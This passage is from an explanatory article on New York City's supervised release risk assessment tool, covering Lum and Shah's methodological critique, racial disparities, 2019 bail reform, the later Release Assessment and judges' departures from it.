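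Lum and Shah found several faults in CJA's version. CJA estimated the probability that a person would be released and the probability that the case would continue past arraignment. It appears to have added the two together to get the overall chance of being in the data, but the sums ranged from about 0.3 to 2, and a probability can't be more than 1. CJA may instead have meant to make two separate corrections, since its model gives each probability its own weight. Either way, it put the probabilities directly into the model without calculating the inverse Mills ratio.

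Even a correct calculation would not have solved the problem, because CJA used logistic regression, which is designed for yes-or-no outcomes such as re-arrest, and the standard Heckman correction is not valid for that kind of model. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) list using it with such outcomes as a common mistake in criminology in *Is the Magic Still There?*. Lum and Shah don't estimate how much a better method would have changed the points, so the error doesn't establish that the final scores were badly wrong.

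Lum and Shah have a milder complaint about how the model handles time. A person whose case lasts a year has more opportunity to be re-arrested than one whose case lasts a month. CJA added the number of days at risk to the model as another item, then gave it no points in the final score. Lum and Shah would have preferred survival analysis, which models the time until re-arrest and follows each person only until their case ends.

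### How CJA arrived at the points

CJA split its data at random into two parts, one to fit the model and one to check it. Analysts usually fit a model on the first part, test it on the second, and then refit it on all the data. CJA instead calculated a set of points from each part and another from the full data, and used a mixture of the three in the final tool.

To get whole numbers, CJA divided each weight by the smallest statistically significant weight and rounded the result. This made the points very sensitive to that smallest weight. In the second part of the data, the weight for being 16 to 19 was 0.539 and the smallest significant weight was 0.085, which gives 6 points. In the full data, the weight for being 16 to 19 was almost the same, at 0.565, but the smallest significant weight was 0.064, which gives 9 points.

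| Item | First part | Second part | Full data | Final tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 16–19 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Age 20–29 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 40 or over | −3 | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| Recent drug conviction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Most of the final points match the second part of the data. The point for people in their twenties seems to come from the full data, and the value for people over 40 looks like an average of the first two columns. Healy's report calls the result a "compromise" but doesn't fully explain the choices. Lum and Shah warn that picking points this way could give some people higher scores than their risk of re-arrest justifies.

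Lum and Shah compared the final scores with those that the full data would have produced. At the median, the hand-picked points were relatively most favourable to young, Black and male defendants. Much of this could be due to a difference of scale rather than an unstated attempt to reduce disparities. Scores from the full data would have run from −22 to 26, while the final tool's ran from −16 to 18. The 18-year-old in the earlier example would have scored 18 instead of 12, and the 35-year-old −21 instead of −15. Narrowing the range lowers high scores and raises low ones, so it favours any group that tends to score high, even if nobody's place in the ranking changes. Whether anyone would have moved to a different risk category depends on where CJA would then have put the cut-offs, and its records don't explain how it chose them well enough to tell.

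### The decisions that MOCJ made

MOCJ, not CJA, chose the outcome, the model and the number of categories. It may also have influenced the final points, but nobody documented how. Ciccolini reports that the developers raised doubts about the training data and the design, and that policymakers made the final decisions.

Elected governments are entitled to make such choices, and some of them can't be settled by statistics. As HRDAG points out, labels such as "low" and "high" are policy decisions. But a defendant barred from supervised release could not have told from the score which parts came from the data and which from policy choices. Advocates often call risk tools "evidence-based", but Lum and Shah thought this one was at best "evidence-informed".

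## The city's response and the argument over bail reform

Apart from CJA's disclaimer of responsibility, no public reply from CJA or MOCJ to Lum and Shah's report is known. The closest thing to one is Shah's second-hand account in *Risk Assessment Biases*, a 2020 episode of the podcast Stats + Stories. He recalled asking the tool's developers why its points didn't match the statistical model. Lum and Shah could find out only that there had been "a decision process by a committee", whose members went by which values looked good to them.

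The city changed supervised release twice in 2019, neither time in response to the report. The first change came four months before the report, and the second had another cause.

### The changes of June and December 2019

In June 2019 the city raised the minimum score for a "high" risk rating, so the tool barred fewer people from supervised release. The city also began admitting 16- to 19-year-olds who were rated "high" or faced certain violent felony charges, and it stopped requiring a relative or friend to confirm a person's ties to the community. Lum and Shah mention the new threshold in their October 2019 report.

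The state legislature had already passed a bail law in April 2019. The law took effect on 1 January 2020 and ended pretrial detention for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies. The Center for Court Innovation reports that the city opened supervised release to all defendants in December 2019 to fit the new law, and doesn't mention Lum and Shah's findings. Participation had been voluntary, but under the law a judge can now order someone into the programme as a condition of release, according to MOCJ's web page *MOCJ Programs*.

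The Center for Court Innovation, which ran part of the programme, also studied the effects of the June changes. Its researchers fitted a straight line to the weekly rates of enrolment and detention from January 2017 until the change. They extended the line to early March 2020 and compared it with the actual rates. The table gives both rates per 1,000 people who could have had that outcome at arraignment.

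| | Enrolled | Enrolled, as predicted | Detained | Detained, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 78 | 39 | 161 | 160 |
| Black | 87 | 44 | 186 | 182 |
| Hispanic | 70 | 36 | 152 | 154 |
| White | 88 | 37 | 130 | 135 |
| Nonviolent felony | 172 | 121 | 261 | 322 |
| Misdemeanor | 53 | 24 | 78 | 72 |

Enrolment was twice what the earlier trend predicted. It grew by similar amounts in each racial group, even though the old cut-off had barred Black defendants about twice as often as White defendants. This may be because much of the growth came from people who had already been eligible.

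Overall detention did not fall below the trend. Detention of people charged with nonviolent felonies did, by 61 per 1,000, while their enrolment in supervised release rose by 50, as one would expect if judges were using supervision in place of jail. Among people charged with misdemeanors, enrolment more than doubled but detention did not fall, so the researchers suspect "net-widening", meaning that judges were supervising people they would otherwise have released without conditions. Defence lawyers had worried about this when they declined to ask for a score.

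These results can't be credited to the June changes alone. About a third of the weeks after June also came after the December opening, when enrolment rose even faster. The researchers repeated part of the analysis without the weeks from November onwards and still found higher enrolment than before June, but they didn't account for the rise already under way. Judges may also have begun adjusting to the bail law before it took effect. The misdemeanor detention figures have a further weakness, because the trend line falls from 157 per 1,000 at the start of 2017 to an average of 72 after June 2019, and a decline that steep had to level off at some point. The evidence for net-widening is therefore mostly the rise in enrolment.

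As more people were released between October 2018 and January 2022, the city's average daily jail population fell by nearly 4,500, but the Black share of it rose from 54% to 58%.

### The dispute over predicting danger

In 2017 Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration was considering bail reform. Opponents feared the reform would let judges consider "dangerousness", which New York's bail law did not allow, and introduce risk scores to measure it.

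That November, 106 organisations and individuals, including the Legal Aid Society, the Bronx Defenders and the New York Civil Liberties Union, objected in *Letter from Community & Advocacy Groups to Governor Cuomo about Bail Reform* (2017). They argued that violent re-arrest is too rare to predict well. In one study they cited, 1.9% of people released before trial were re-arrested for a violent crime. Even among people whom a widely used tool in Kentucky had flagged for violence, only 8.6% were arrested for a new violent crime. They also argued that such tools would inevitably rate more people of colour "high risk", and that any tool built for New York would draw on data from the stop-and-frisk years. On the last point, they quoted Laurel Eckhouse of HRDAG, who later wrote *Layers of Bias* with Lum.

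Some of their evidence came from places that had already adopted risk scores. A new tool in Kentucky had made almost no difference to release or re-arrest rates, and pretrial detention had risen in Lucas County, Ohio. Detention had fallen in New Jersey, but they answered that New Jersey also gave defendants a prompt hearing on the evidence before detaining them, which New York did not. They wanted the state to end bail and pretrial detention for all misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies and to presume release even for violent ones. The law passed in 2019 met a good part of these demands and did not include dangerousness as a criterion.

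Lum and Shah's findings on the arrest data and on racial disparity support much of this case. But the letter was about tools that would be used to jail people, whereas the supervised release tool determined who could enter an alternative to jail. Someone it barred could still have paid bail or gone home without conditions.

Picard and colleagues drew a different conclusion from similar facts. They found a large racial gap in their own research-only tool and asked what would happen if New York's courts used it under different policies. The table shows the share of people arrested in 2015 whom judges detained, and the shares they would have detained if they had followed each of three policies exactly.

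| Policy | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Detain the top two of five risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Detain the top category only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Detain the top two categories, but only on a violent felony or domestic violence charge | 13% | 14% | 13% |

The last policy halves detention and nearly removes the racial difference in it. Picard and colleagues conclude that courts should keep risk scores but use them only for serious charges.

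Detaining only people in the highest-risk category would have affected Black and White people less evenly than the totals suggest. Among people with no re-arrest in the next two years, it would have detained 10% of Black people and 3% of White people. Judges actually detained 21% of the Black people in this group and between 15% and 17% of the White people (the study gives both figures). The policy would have spared many people of both races, but Black people would have been more than three times as likely as White people to be jailed needlessly, compared with slightly more likely under the judges' decisions. The comparison is also a little unfair to the judges, because people in jail have less time in which to be re-arrested and the study didn't adjust for that.

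A court could not have adopted these policies either, because they involve detaining people for predicted re-arrest, which New York law did not allow. The 2020 law came close to enacting half of the last policy by ruling out pretrial jail for most lesser charges, but it did not give judges a re-arrest score for the other charges.

Still, Picard and colleagues are right that the alternative to a flawed score is a judge, and judges also have a poor record. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) cite several studies from New York and elsewhere, including work by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull on racial discrimination in bail decisions, as evidence that judges often misjudge risk, detain more people than necessary and detain Black people disproportionately. Their own study tests this more directly by comparing judges' decisions with a score that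 treats racial groups almost alike.

### The Release Assessment and what judges do with it

CJA has advised New York's judges on who is likely to return to court since the 1970s. In November 2019 it began using the current score, the Release Assessment, which replaced a version from 2003 (Peterson, 2020, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*). MOCJ oversaw this project too. The score runs from 0 to 25, and a higher number means a better chance of attending every court date. It leads to one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, "consider all options", or no release on recognizance. Judges are free to ignore the recommendation, which they could not do with a "high" rating from the supervised release tool.

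The new score's makers analysed more than 1.6 million cases and tested the score for racial fairness before courts began using it. According to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural science nonprofit, they compared racial groups by how often the score recommended release and how often people rated high risk went on to attend every court date. UChicago Urban Labs' technical report, *Updating the NYC CJA Release Assessment*, also examines whether the same score meant the same attendance rate for each race. These checks correspond roughly to demographic parity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity, the three standards that the supervised release tool had failed. The checks are very unlikely to have been a reaction to Lum and Shah, who published only a month before the score came into use.

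CJA checked the score again on cases from 2022 and 2023, in Kitzmiller and Gewirtz (2025), *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment*. Goh and colleagues report an AUC of 0.80, well above the supervised release tool's. They also report that the score recommended release for 85% of Black people, 86% of Hispanic people and 81% of White people. Of those it recommended and judges released, 90% attended every court date.

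The letter to Cuomo had called racial disparity inevitable in tools that predict danger. The Release Assessment predicts court attendance instead, and Goh and colleagues suggest this may be why it avoids the usual pattern of disparity. That fits Ciccolini's case for predicting missed court dates, but missed dates are an imperfect measure of flight. Shah pointed out in the podcast interview that people also miss court because they forgot, couldn't find childcare, or never got the notice.

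The new tool also mixes policy choices with statistics. For scores between 12 and 18, the recommendation depends on the charge, and someone facing a violent felony needs a higher score than someone facing a misdemeanor. People charged with violent felonies are more likely than others to return to court, but the designers set this rule because they assumed judges would want more certainty before releasing them.

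Goh and colleagues examined 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The score recommended release on recognizance in 88% of them, and judges granted it in 63%. The difference was concentrated in felony cases. When the score recommended release, judges agreed in 83% of misdemeanor cases, 51% of nonviolent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. Only 39% of people charged with a violent felony were released on recognizance even when they had a perfect score of 25, which corresponds to a 96% chance of attending every court date.

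Judges also departed from the score unevenly by race. The next table covers violent felony cases in which it recommended release.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Bail set | 44% | 39% | 29% |

Differences in the cases explain some of the gap. Black people were 17 percentage points less likely than White people to get release on recognizance, and 9 points less likely after controlling for criminal history, charge class, housing and other factors. Much of the 8-point reduction came from accounting for the extra weight judges gave to convictions, warrants and unstable housing, which the score had already counted. The data didn't include the exact charge, so some of the remaining 9 points may come from differences the researchers couldn't see. They don't claim that the result proves overt racial bias.

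It also doesn't prove that judges were rejecting the score, because nobody knows how often they looked at it. CJA had planned to send observers to arraignments to record whether the judge or lawyers mentioned the score. Judges also have legal reasons to depart from the score. The bail law lists many factors they must consider, and 2022 amendments added a history of using or possessing guns and whether the alleged crime caused "serious harm". In violent felony cases involving weapons, judges followed a recommendation of release only 11% of the time.

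The study supports Picard and colleagues' complaint about unaided judgment, since people with similar risk scores received different treatment. But it also undermines their scenarios, which assume that judges follow the recommendation based on the score. A fair score doesn't produce fair decisions if judges can set it aside, and when a score is binding, as with the supervised release tool, its disparities directly affect defendants.

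### Whether people rated "high" would have benefited

Lum and Shah end by questioning the city's assumption that people rated "high" were unsuitable for supervised release. Nobody had shown that these people would do badly in the program, and none of the fairness tests could determine whether they would.

The answer could reverse the case for excluding higher-risk people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervision lowers felony re-arrest by a fifth for everyone. It would keep 34 of every 1,000 people with a 17% risk from being re-arrested, but only 12 of every 1,000 with a 6% risk. If the programme has limited places and aims to prevent re-arrests, the city would have been turning away the people it could help most.

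This holds only if the people the tool turned away would otherwise have been free. Someone in jail can't be arrested for a felony on the street, so moving that person to supervised release could add re-arrests even if the programme worked well. But jail also does harm, which Lum had studied with Ma and Baiocchi in a 2017 paper on how bail affects case outcomes for poor defendants in New York. HRDAG says its causal research confirms that cash bail affects verdicts, so a person the tool barred might also have faced a worse outcome in court.

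The programme's early results couldn't settle the question, because they came almost entirely from people rated below "high". Since December 2019 it has taken everyone. According to MOCJ's *LL34 Annual Report for FY25* (2025), the city spent $108 million on supervised release in the year to June 2025 and served 23,386 people. Each person is assigned to one of two tiers, and Tier 2 has more requirements. The nonprofits may set the tier based on the charge and the risk of missing court, or a judge may set it. Predicted felony re-arrest, the basis of the old tool, is no longer among the stated criteria.

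| Borough | Felony re-arrest, Tier 1 | Felony re-arrest, Tier 2 | Court attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 10% | 17% | 89% |
| Brooklyn | 16% | 23% | 81% |
| Manhattan | 14% | 22% | 84% |
| Queens | 9% | 19% | 93% |
| Staten Island | 15% | 23% | 87% |

In every borough the Tier 2 rate is at least as high as the 17% that CJA had found for the "high" category. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because MOCJ counts only new felony cases that reach court while a person is enrolled. But the programme now supervises many people whose risk of re-arrest is about as high as that of the people it used to exclude.

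Whether it helps them is much less clear. Participants had between 35% and 57% fewer felony arrests in the year after they entered than in the year before, depending on the borough. MOCJ warns against reading too much into this, because people often enter the programme when their arrests are at a peak and the number would probably have fallen anyway. The report has no comparison group, and it doesn't separate this result by tier. Comparing boroughs with different staffing doesn't give a clear answer either. Case managers had 54 clients each in Brooklyn and 18 each in Manhattan, yet the overall re-arrest rates were almost the same, at 19% and 18%.

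The city has moved towards giving more help to the people it expects to do worst. An MOCJ planning document lists $22.2 million for intensive case management for groups who "statistically perform the worst" in supervised release. The legal scholar Mayson has argued more generally for using prediction this way, with courts responding to risk "with support rather than restraint" where they can. Demand for alternatives to jail is likely to grow. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has promised to close the jails on Rikers Island and hold fewer people, and in late 2026 he chose a former prosecutor, Sherene Crawford, to run MOCJ (Feuerherd, 2026, *Mamdani taps new criminal justice director as NYC eyes Rikers closure*).

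A pilot of the intensive version could provide the first good evidence on who benefits. There weren't enough spots for everyone eligible, so the city assigned places at random. MDRC's *Intensive Case Management in NYC's Supervised Release Program* sets out a plan to compare people who got a place with those who received ordinary supervision. Random assignment removes the main weakness of MOCJ's before-and-after figures. The comparison can show whether extra support helps people who are struggling in the programme, but not whether they would have done just as well with no supervision.
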